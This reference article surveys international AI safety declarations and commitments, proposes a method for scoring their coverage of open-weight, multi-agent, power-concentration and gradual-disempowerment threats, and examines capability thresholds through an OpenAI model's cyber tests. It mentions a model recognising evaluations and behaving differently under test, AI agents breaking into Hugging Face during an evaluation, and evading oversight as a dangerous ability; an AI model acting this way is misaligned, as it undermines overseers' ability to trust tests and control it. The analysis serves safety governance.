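# Threat models that the shared measures of international AI safety documents leave uncovered

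## The international documents and the measures they share

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety became a matter for international diplomacy in autumn 2023, when the G7 governments published a code of conduct for AI developers and the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments, companies and groups of scientists have since issued more texts on the most capable AI systems. A consensus document is a statement, declaration, commitment or report on AI safety that parties from several countries have agreed. None of the main consensus documents is legally binding. The same proposals recur across them: testing a model before release, setting a limit on acceptable risk, publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents. A shared measure is an action or research priority that recurs in documents from different convenors.

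A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Most shared measures are based on one threat model, in which a company trains a powerful model, the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, and the company has a chance to notice this and hold the model back. Researchers have described several quite different threat models, including the spread of models that anyone can download, conflict among many AI systems, the use of AI by a few people to take power, and the gradual loss of human influence.

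### Declarations, codes and company promises

The earliest text, dated 30 October 2023, is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). G7 leaders (2023) welcomed it in a joint statement. It lists eleven voluntary actions for organisations that build the most advanced systems. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil-society groups may all endorse it.

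Days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It assigns a particularly strong responsibility for safety to developers of "frontier" AI, meaning chiefly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Ten countries, not including China, also backed a statement on *Safety Testing* (2023), along with the EU and leading AI companies. The UK government published both documents.

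The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration with an annex on cooperation in safety science, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer, more specific statement. China signed none of these texts. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three.

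In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, 16 developers made voluntary promises about how they would assess and limit severe risks. They included Zhipu.ai from China, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Of all the documents, this one sets out the most detailed duties.

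The later summits turned to other subjects. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China and India signed but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The statement's priorities include access to AI, the future of work and the environment. A year later in New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a nonbinding declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later count of 91. The declaration has seven pillars, and their subjects include access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, and economic growth, according to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

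In July 2026 all members of the United Nations met in Geneva for their first meeting on AI governance, according to the EU's delegation in the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The organisers had collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments' ranking helps explain why most concrete safety promises still date from 2023 and 2024.

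### Scientific statements and reports

Senior scientists from China and the West have also issued statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, signed the Beijing and Venice statements. In Beijing, the signatories proposed red lines, including a ban on systems that can copy themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. In the Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states for emergency preparedness, a Safety Assurance Framework and independent research on verification.

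Singapore has convened two larger meetings. The first, in April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries and led to *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda covering risk assessment, development and control. The second, in May 2026, had participants from 13 countries and led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a July agenda with a companion report on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Contributors took part as individuals, so the participation of OpenAI and Alibaba staff did not commit either company to anything.

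The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a different kind of document, a synthesis of existing evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) released it in February 2026 with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The printed list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback, and governments are not bound by the findings or required to agree with them.

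### The shared measures

Nearly every document includes tests for dangerous capabilities. Before release, the developer has to find out whether a model can break into computer systems, evade human oversight or help a novice build a biological weapon. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The G7 code includes testing at several checkpoints, which are fixed moments, such as release, when a developer must assess a model before going on.

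Testers use benchmarks, deliberate attacks on the model (red-teaming) and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without the model. Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour testers find with any of these methods is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. They also cite Apollo Research, a testing organisation, which found that Claude 4.6 recognised the tests so often that the results could not count as reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

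Thresholds are meant to link test results to action: a threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the developer must take a specified step. For example, if a model could substantially help someone planning a cyberattack, the developer must add certain safeguards before going further. The UK government's 2023 paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes an early version of this approach, called "responsible capability scaling". At Seoul, the companies agreed to set out their thresholds, explain how they chose them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation keeps the risk below the threshold.

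Each company sets its own thresholds, however, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The ministers at Seoul wanted more widely shared thresholds. They planned to identify them with industry, scientists and civil society, and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

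A safety framework is the public document in which a company sets out its thresholds, its tests and what it will do if a model fails them. The Seoul signatories committed to publishing one by the Paris summit. Twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes conditions for halting development among the elements these policies share. But a company can publish a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve frameworks with established risk-management practice. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median of about 18%.

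Incident reporting begins after release, when the tests end. Under the G7 code, developers are to monitor for misuse and malfunction and to work towards sharing reports with industry, governments, researchers and civil society. The leaders at Seoul listed monitoring harms and incidents among possible steps for their new safety institutes and other partners. The company commitments are weaker, because the signatories agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities but accepted no explicit duty to report incidents themselves. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists at Venice wanted experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

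Companies that grade their own models have a conflict of interest, so the documents call for outside evaluation. The ministers at Seoul accepted an "increasing role" for governments in promoting credible external evaluations where a frontier model could pose severe risks. The companies agreed only to consider results from independent evaluators and governments as appropriate, which leaves them free to decide who examines a model and when. Casper and Mindermann want secure facilities where an evaluator can examine a model without access to its parameters and without the developer learning which tests the evaluator ran.

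A safety case goes beyond a test report. It is a structured argument in which the developer models the risks, states its assumptions and tries to show that the system is safe. The Venice statement also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines.

Research on verification covers both whether a system behaves as its specification requires and whether a company or state is keeping its promises. The second problem matters most for any future agreement between rivals, and for it the 2026 Singapore agenda includes hardware mechanisms that would let a party prove compliance without revealing its secrets. So far this research measure consists of requests to researchers and to the states that might fund them, and nobody has to deliver a working method by any date.

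Societal resilience, the newest of the shared measures, is a society's capacity to absorb, respond to and recover from AI-related harm that was not prevented. It filled one subsection of the 2025 Singapore agenda. Casper and Mindermann made it the fourth pillar in 2026 because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. The work includes monitoring deployed AI agents, patching critical infrastructure faster and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Bengio and colleagues add tools that detect AI-generated content and stronger institutions for novel threats. Both texts are scientific, so they do not specify which ministry, regulator or company would pay for this work.

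### What the authors left out on purpose

Some of the gaps follow from the documents' stated limits. Tegmark and colleagues confined the first Singapore agenda to technical research on general-purpose AI, "excluding AI policy research", and added that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. Casper and Mindermann sort their priorities by policy area and argue that better methods will achieve little without stronger incentives and accountability, but they kept the exclusion in 2026 and call their text a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". Proposals about who may control an AI system, or how a state should tax automated work, therefore had no place on the agenda, whatever the participants thought of them.

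Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 report makes no specific policy recommendations. In his foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, lists concentration of power among the report's subjects, but the table of contents has no section on it.

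The company commitments apply only to frontier models, and the definition of a frontier model shifts as the best models improve. On a literal reading, a model six months behind the best falls outside the definition, even if it has every capability that was considered alarming six months earlier. Casper and Mindermann estimate that downloadable models lag the frontier by 3 to 12 months.

It would be unfair, then, to read every omission as a judgement that the danger is small. But people who rely on the documents for protection are about as exposed whether a measure was left out by accident or on purpose.

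### The four scenarios

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In this scenario, such models acquire dangerous abilities and spread, users remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Testing before release can still help, but the developer no longer controls the model once it is released.

Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interactions between AI systems rather than from one system alone. Agents working for different owners might collude against customers or drive each other into an escalating conflict, even if each one had passed its own tests.

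In the power concentration threat model, a small group uses AI to seize power or to entrench its power beyond correction. The group could be the management of an AI company or part of a government, and the shared measures put companies and governments in charge of testing, thresholds and oversight.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Each step may be legal, profitable and popular, and no single AI release marks the point where someone should have stopped.

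The scientists involved are aware of these threats. Casper and Mindermann treat the safety of open-weight models as a research priority, include multi-agent stability among the principles of their companion report, and briefly discuss gradual disempowerment. But these mentions and research topics fall short of measures that specify what a named actor should do.

That distance matters because the documents affect more than their signatories. Legislators already use company safety frameworks as a source, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are turning voluntary practices into legal requirements. Casper and Mindermann hope that their agenda will inform research funding. A scenario that no measure covers will therefore probably have no statute, budget or responsible official either, unless an existing rule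 such as competition law or a constitutional safeguard happens to cover it. A company could pass every test, stay below every threshold and publish an excellent framework while one of these harms was under way. At least two of the harms would be hard to correct late, because nobody can recall published weights and an entrenched group could block reform.

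## How to score whether a document covers a scenario

To claim that a document leaves a scenario uncovered, a reader needs a procedure that someone else could repeat and get the same answer. A workable procedure is to choose the documents, group successive editions, extract the measures, decide which measures count as widely endorsed, score each group against each scenario, and record incidental coverage in a separate column.

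### Choosing and grouping the documents

A text counts as a consensus document only if parties from several countries agreed to it. This requirement decides most of the selection, because it excludes national laws and the frameworks of single companies, however influential they are. For each remaining text, the reader records the date, the convenor, the parties and the capacity in which they took part, and anything explicitly excluded from the scope. The exclusions are easy to skip, but a score of 0 is hard to interpret without them.

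Successive editions can inflate a count. A reader who counted both Singapore agendas and their companion report would let one convenor endorse the same measure three times. The IDAIS statements raise the same problem. The remedy is to sort the texts into families. A family consists of the texts that one convenor, or one series of meetings, produced for one kind of party. By this rule there are six:

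- the G7 code of conduct;
- the governments' declarations from the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi;
- the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at Seoul;
- the IDAIS statements;
- the Singapore agendas and their companion report;
- the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report.

Some of these choices are open to dispute. One could treat each summit as its own family, since the hosts and signatories differed, but then government families would outnumber all the others in any count. The company commitments came out of the same summit as the Seoul ministers' statement, but they deserve their own family because a company's promise about its own conduct is a different kind of evidence from a government's hope that companies will act responsibly.

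When each new edition in a family of documents updates the last, as with the International AI Safety Report, the reader scores the latest edition. Summit declarations do not replace earlier ones, and the New Delhi declaration did not cancel what ministers agreed at Seoul, so the reader scores each declaration and uses the highest score for the family.

### Deciding which measures are widely endorsed

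To extract the measures, the reader copies out every sentence that assigns someone an action, keeping the actor, the verb and any qualifier such as "as appropriate". It is better to keep related entries separate at first, because merging them changes the count. Thresholds and the IDAIS red lines, for example, could count as one measure or two.

A measure can reasonably be called widely endorsed if it appears in at least three families. The International AI Safety Report does not count towards the three, because it makes no specific recommendations. Scientists wrote only two of the other five families, so any measure that passes has the support of some governments or companies.

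Under a looser rule, two families would be enough, and a description in the International AI Safety Report would count as one of them. Under a stricter rule, a measure would need three families that each assign it to a named actor. Here is a rough count for six of the shared measures:

| Measure | Families that contain it | Looser rule | Proposed rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | G7, summits, companies, Singapore | passes | passes | passes |
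| Incident reporting | G7, summits, IDAIS | passes | passes | fails |
| Outside evaluation | Summits, companies, Singapore | passes | passes | fails |
| Thresholds | Summits, companies, and IDAIS if red lines count | passes | passes only with red lines | fails |
| Research on verification | IDAIS, Singapore | passes | fails | fails |
| Societal resilience | Singapore, International AI Safety Report | passes | fails | fails |

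All six measures pass the looser rule, three or four pass the proposed one, and only testing passes the stricter one. Incident reporting fails the stricter rule because the leaders at Seoul listed it only as a possible step. Borderline wording could change some rows by one family, but the pattern would probably stay the same.

The choice of rule directly affects the scores for the four scenarios. Testing is the measure most closely tied to the scenario of one company with one dangerous model. Under the stricter rule, a reader has little else to count toward the other scenarios, but the looser rule also allows credit for work on resilience and verification. Reporting the result under more than one rule takes little extra work and shows which conclusions depend on the choice.

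### The scale from 0 to 3

A document gets a coverage score of 0 if it does not mention the scenario, 1 if it names the scenario as a risk, 2 if it makes the scenario a research priority, and 3 if it includes a measure that specifies what a named actor should do about the scenario.

These invented sentences show how the scores would apply to collusion among AI agents. "Agents that work for different owners may collude" would earn a 1. "Researchers should develop methods to detect collusion among agents" would earn a 2. "Operators of trading agents should log the messages between them and give the logs to the market regulator" would earn a 3, because it identifies the actor, the action and the recipient. "Stakeholders should address collusion" is phrased as an instruction but would still earn a 1, because it doesn't specify who should do what.

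A score of 3 describes how specific a measure is, not whether it is binding or would work. None of the main consensus documents is binding. The reader should note any weakening phrase, such as "as appropriate", next to the score to distinguish a qualified promise from a firm one. To score a 3, the action must also interrupt a step that leads to the harm. If a document names power concentration as a danger and elsewhere makes developers responsible for labeling AI-generated images, those two passages do not justify a 3 for power concentration.

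The levels are ranks, and the distance from 0 to 1 need not equal the distance from 2 to 3, so an average such as 1.4 would be meaningless. It is more useful to report the highest score for a scenario and how many families reach it. The reader should keep the sentence that justifies each score above 0, and a second person should score the texts without seeing the first scores. Most disagreements will be about whether an actor is specific enough, and the two scorers can settle those by comparing the sentences they kept.

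Incidental coverage, which is protection from a measure designed against a different danger, belongs in its own column. For example, governments and scientists asked for incident reports mainly with misuse and malfunction in mind, but a regulator who reads enough of them might notice that agents from several companies are failing together. If incidental coverage counted towards the main score, general measures such as testing and reporting would push almost every scenario towards 3, and the table would no longer show gaps that still exist. Incidental protection is also fragile, because the people who maintain a measure can change it to suit its original purpose without noticing what else depended on it.

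### What a larger mapping found

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues AI risks, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have applied a similar method to a much larger collection. They used CSET's AGORA archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents. In the pilot, CSET explains, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. It then used one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify over 950 documents. By April 2026 the collection had grown to more than 1,000, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

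The model scored each document on 24 types of risk, or subdomains, using the rubric from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A document scores 1 if it does not mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly but gives no specific measures, and 3 if it describes explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The document must also deal with the risk itself. For example, a law that creates an oversight board does not cover "governance failure" unless it describes how such a board might fail.

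This rubric has no level for research priorities. That may matter little for a collection made up mostly of laws and bills, but it would matter a great deal for consensus documents, which include the Singapore family of research agendas. Two pages on the need to study collusion among agents could score 2 or 3, depending on what the model counted as a "governance measure".

Across the whole archive, the least covered subdomains were AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency had the most coverage. Hung and colleagues took a more uniform subset, 684 US federal documents with their last major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, and separated mentions from what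 they call good coverage, which is a score of 3:

| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

Nearly half of the documents mention security vulnerabilities, and a little over 1% mention multi-agent risks. None of the 24 subdomains receives good coverage in more than half of the documents that mention it, so brief treatment is normal in this collection. But a regulator looking for a worked-out federal measure can consult 73 texts on security and only one on power centralization. Hung and colleagues suggest that distributive questions are hard to agree on, and that multi-agent risks are new and technical, with no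 clear answer about who is accountable. They also warn against reading much into percentages based on so few documents, since one more text with good coverage would double the figure for either power centralization or multi-agent risks.

The mapping has limits. Its documents are mostly American, federal and written in English, and many are proposals that never became law. They are also a different kind of text from the consensus documents, so the mapping offers a comparison but cannot replace scoring the international texts. The archive usually leaves out laws that apply to everyone, such as competition law, unless legislators have tailored them to AI. A risk can therefore look neglected in the archive even though ordinary law deals with it.

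The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to over-attribute coverage when a text contains governance-related language. Errors are therefore more likely to have raised a score than lowered it, which makes the low scores somewhat more credible than the high ones. However, the comparison between the model and human reviewers covered only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes its results as indicative, and a systematic validation study is still under way. Anyone who uses a language model to score consensus documents should read every passage that the model scored above 0 to check the score.

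The 24 subdomains also fit the four scenarios imperfectly. None corresponds to open-weight models, because the list sorts risks by the kind of harm, and open release is a way many risks spread. Gradual disempowerment falls partly under each of three subdomains: loss of human agency, devaluation of human effort and power centralization. Power centralization is broader than the scenario of a small group taking power, since its definition includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. A bill about sharing the profits of automation could therefore count as covering power centralization even if it had no provisions to stop a coup.

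### Coverage compared with expert concern

Low coverage would matter less if the neglected risks were minor. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 subdomains, which makes the two projects easy to compare. They used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in which experts see one another's ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

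For each risk in which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), for the period up to 2030. The severity score is the average of the five levels, weighted by these percentages. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert who assigns 20% to negligible, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic harm has an expected severity of 2.55.

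Power centralization scored 3.47 out of 5, between substantial and severe and only 0.02 below the highest score of any risk. The experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk, the estimate fell only to 11%. One expert's explanation was that the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Power centralization is among the five most severe risks in the survey and the five least covered in the archive.

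But it is easy to exaggerate how stubborn the risk is, since the experts estimated that pragmatic efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by about two fifths. The cut was proportionally a little larger for dangerous capabilities, from 21.5% to 12%, and larger still for competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers and states to race, from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately left "pragmatic efforts" undefined, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

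The 18.0% needs even more care because the definition of catastrophe is lenient. Harm counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any of ten areas, such as deaths, financial loss, civil rights or democratic norms. More than one million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of $100 billion. For democratic norms, the top level is global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. An authoritarian takeover that is neither global nor permanent ranks one level lower, as severe. An expert who expected a few dominant AI firms to cost everyone else $100 billion could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a permanent authoritarian regime. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equivalent, and that lock-in may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

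Forecasting tournaments have used a much higher threshold, for example 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Quoting the 18.0% as the chance of an AI-enabled coup would be a mistake. It is better evidence of how the risks rank, since the experts used the same scale for every risk. But the experts were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, and the 80 who claimed expertise in power centralization may worry about it more than others do. A separate question gives some reassurance about the ranking, because all 272 experts answered it and considered all 24 risks. When they chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization, more than any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks.

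Experts were less concerned about multi-agent risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, whose supplement reports that 109 experts claimed expertise in the subject. Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe, so their average severity was no higher than 3.44, the score of the fifth. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%, but multi-agent risks were not among them, so their chance was between 5% and about 10%. The case that they are neglected therefore rests more on how few documents address them than on exceptional severity.

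The written comments in the supplement help explain the lower rank. One expert regarded multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in themselves, and thought that controls on each deployed system could prevent agents from coordinating cyberattacks. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to switch them off to find a fault. Measures against cyberattacks already provide much incidental coverage on the first view but very little on the second, because the fault would lie in the interactions. A reader can use the separate column for incidental coverage to record this disagreement without resolving it.

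Severity should also have its own column. A severe scenario that a document never mentions still scores 0 for coverage, and a mild one that it addresses with a precise measure scores 3. If readers let their concern about a scenario influence its coverage score, they can no longer compare severity with coverage.

### A false positive in a foreword

Even a careful reader can score a document too high by relying on its foreword. The Indian minister's foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists concentration of power among the report's subjects, but the table of contents has no section on it. A reader who relied on the foreword would give the report at least a 1 for concentration of power.

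Neither the foreword nor the table of contents is enough for a score. The foreword is one official's introduction to work that other people wrote, and the minister may have had the wider scope of the earlier edition in mind. The table of contents shows only the topics that the authors gave a heading. They could discuss the concentration of power in a paragraph on labour markets or surveillance without naming it in a heading.

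The reader therefore has to search the body before scoring. A search for "power" alone will return computing power, electrical power and powerful models. Other useful search terms are "concentration", "monopoly", "market share", "authoritarian", "coup", "entrench" and "surveillance", and the reader should check each passage in context. Passages on market concentration are especially easy to misjudge. For example, a passage on the small number of firms that supply AI chips does not count if it discusses fragile supply chains without suggesting that those firms could use AI to escape control.

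If the search finds nothing outside the foreword, the score is 0, with a note that the minister mentioned the subject. A passage that names the danger would earn a 1, and one that calls for research on it would earn a 2. The report could not earn a 3 because it makes no specific policy recommendations. Working out each document's maximum score in advance helps readers judge how much a low score can mean.

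### Other errors in scoring

The most common error is to count a mention of a scenario as a measure against it. Of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, 21 mention power centralization but only one gives it good coverage, so counting mentions would overstate how much federal policy does about it.

Counting mentions is still useful for finding out who has noticed a risk. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and recorded an "acknowledgement" whenever a company recognised an AI risk, whether or not it described any response. Even by this undemanding standard, almost no company acknowledged power centralization. As in the larger mapping, a language model did the first coding, but human reviewers then checked every classification, which has not yet been done for the larger mapping. On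 the 0 to 3 scale, an acknowledgement without a response scores 1.

Readers also mistake an omission for a judgement. The Singapore agendas exclude policy research, so their lack of rules on who may control an AI system is not evidence of how seriously the participants took the question. The score is still 0, but the reader should mark it "0, outside scope" to distinguish it from a 0 for a document that could have addressed the danger and did not, which is much stronger evidence of neglect. The same caution applies to the archive in the MIT and CSET mapping, where competition law is absent because of how the curators chose the documents.

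A research topic on the 2026 Singapore agenda scores a 2 because the contributors did not commit their employers to it. Readers may mistake such a topic for a commitment, especially when well-known companies appear in the list of contributors. The score would rise to 3 if a later edition named the body that should carry out the work and what it should deliver.

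## When a threshold at a checkpoint can work

A measure can receive a coverage score of 3 and still fail to prevent the harm. Whether a threshold works depends on the kind of danger.

### The rule, step by step

A developer derives an indicator from a threat model. The indicator is a measurable property of an AI model that shows how close the model is to making the harm possible. Testers measure it at a checkpoint. If the result reaches the threshold, the developer holds the model back and adds safeguards until the remaining risk falls to an accepted level.

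In simple notation, I(m) is the measured indicator for model m, and L is the line. R(m, S) is the risk that remains once safeguards S are in place, and A is the accepted level of risk. The rule is then:

- if I(m) < L, the developer may go on;
- if I(m) ≥ L, the developer holds m until R(m, S) ≤ A.

L limits ability and A limits risk. A developer can define L with great care and still leave A vague.

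A biological test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, illustrates the steps. The threat model is a novice who builds a known biological weapon. OpenAI assumes that practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles, so one indicator is a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The threshold is 80%, the consensus score of experts. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many questions, and refusals are weak evidence about ability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. Three of the four tests for this danger ended above their thresholds, and OpenAI kept the matching safeguards in place.

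Without that correction, Astra would have passed this test. Since any such test gives only a lower bound, I(m) is usually too low. A cautious developer therefore adds a margin d and holds the model when I(m) + d ≥ L. With a larger margin, fewer dangerous models pass, but more harmless ones are held. How large d should be depends on how people weigh an accident against a delay, so no test can determine it.

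The position of the checkpoint matters too. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out that the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track a model that a company was already using in its own research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with this through two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

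### Five conditions

The rule depends on several assumptions, each of which can be stated as a condition. The resulting test is this reference's own synthesis, and no consensus document uses it.

| Condition | Part of the rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded object | m | Testers can identify the thing that causes the harm and examine it as a unit |
| Advance indicator | I(m) | A measurement rises before the harm occurs |
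| Definable line | L and A | Careful people with the same results would agree on whether a model has crossed |
| Independent gatekeeper | the comparison with L and A | Someone who does not profit from going ahead makes the decision |
| Effective hold | "holds m" | Keeping the model back interrupts the path to the harm |

If there is no bounded object to test, harm can occur even when every test finds nothing wrong. For example, every lorry on a road may be under the weight limit at a weighbridge, but the bridge beyond it may still collapse if forty of them cross at once.

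Without an advance indicator, people can measure a danger only once it causes harm. This is tolerable when the harm is small and reversible, and much ordinary product safety works this way. It is a poor method for a danger that might kill thousands of people the first time it occurs.

Without a line, people postpone the argument until the developer has a finished model, a launch date and a test result that nobody agreed in advance how to read. The same happens if the developer has fixed L but not A, except that everyone then accepts that the model is dangerous and argues about whether the safeguards are good enough.

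There is a case for an independent gatekeeper even when developers act in good faith. A developer bears most of the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from an accident, so its staff have a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. Making decisions public can partly offset this incentive, because outsiders can then object.

The condition people most easily take for granted is that holding a model back will prevent harm. Even a perfect test achieves little if a competitor releases an equivalent model the following week, a thief already has a copy, or the damage occurs while the developer is still training and testing the model.

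OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses thresholds to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The measurability requirement is close to the advance indicator above, but OpenAI's criteria do not cover who decides or whether a hold would work. They also exclude harms that build up slowly and that people could in principle repair. A company that applies these criteria conscientiously will end up with a list of dangers that thresholds suit, so a danger's absence from the list is no evidence about its size.

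### The cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

A threshold is well suited to cyberattacks because testers can have a model attempt one in a laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI defined Critical cyber ability. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

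Sixteen months later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in the model Astra, which was still unreleased. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools. This illustrates the margin d, since OpenAI acted while it was still unsure whether Astra had Critical ability.

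OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other Astra workloads. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and judged the safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

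The threshold was only partly responsible for this. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI links the two-week training pause to that incident. Only the restrictions announced on 7 August followed directly from the doubt about Astra's level. Because the accident and the threshold both gave OpenAI reason to hold back within a few weeks, nobody outside the company can tell how long the hold would have lasted with the threshold alone.

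Several kinds of test supported the declaration. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of these flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and the model again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

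The most informative tests had no answer prepared in advance. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of widely used software and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections and asked for an attack on the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

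Irregular, an outside firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI limited what most users could do with the released model. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted security professionals. A small group of testers got access for advanced security work first, and wider access through the programme was to follow.

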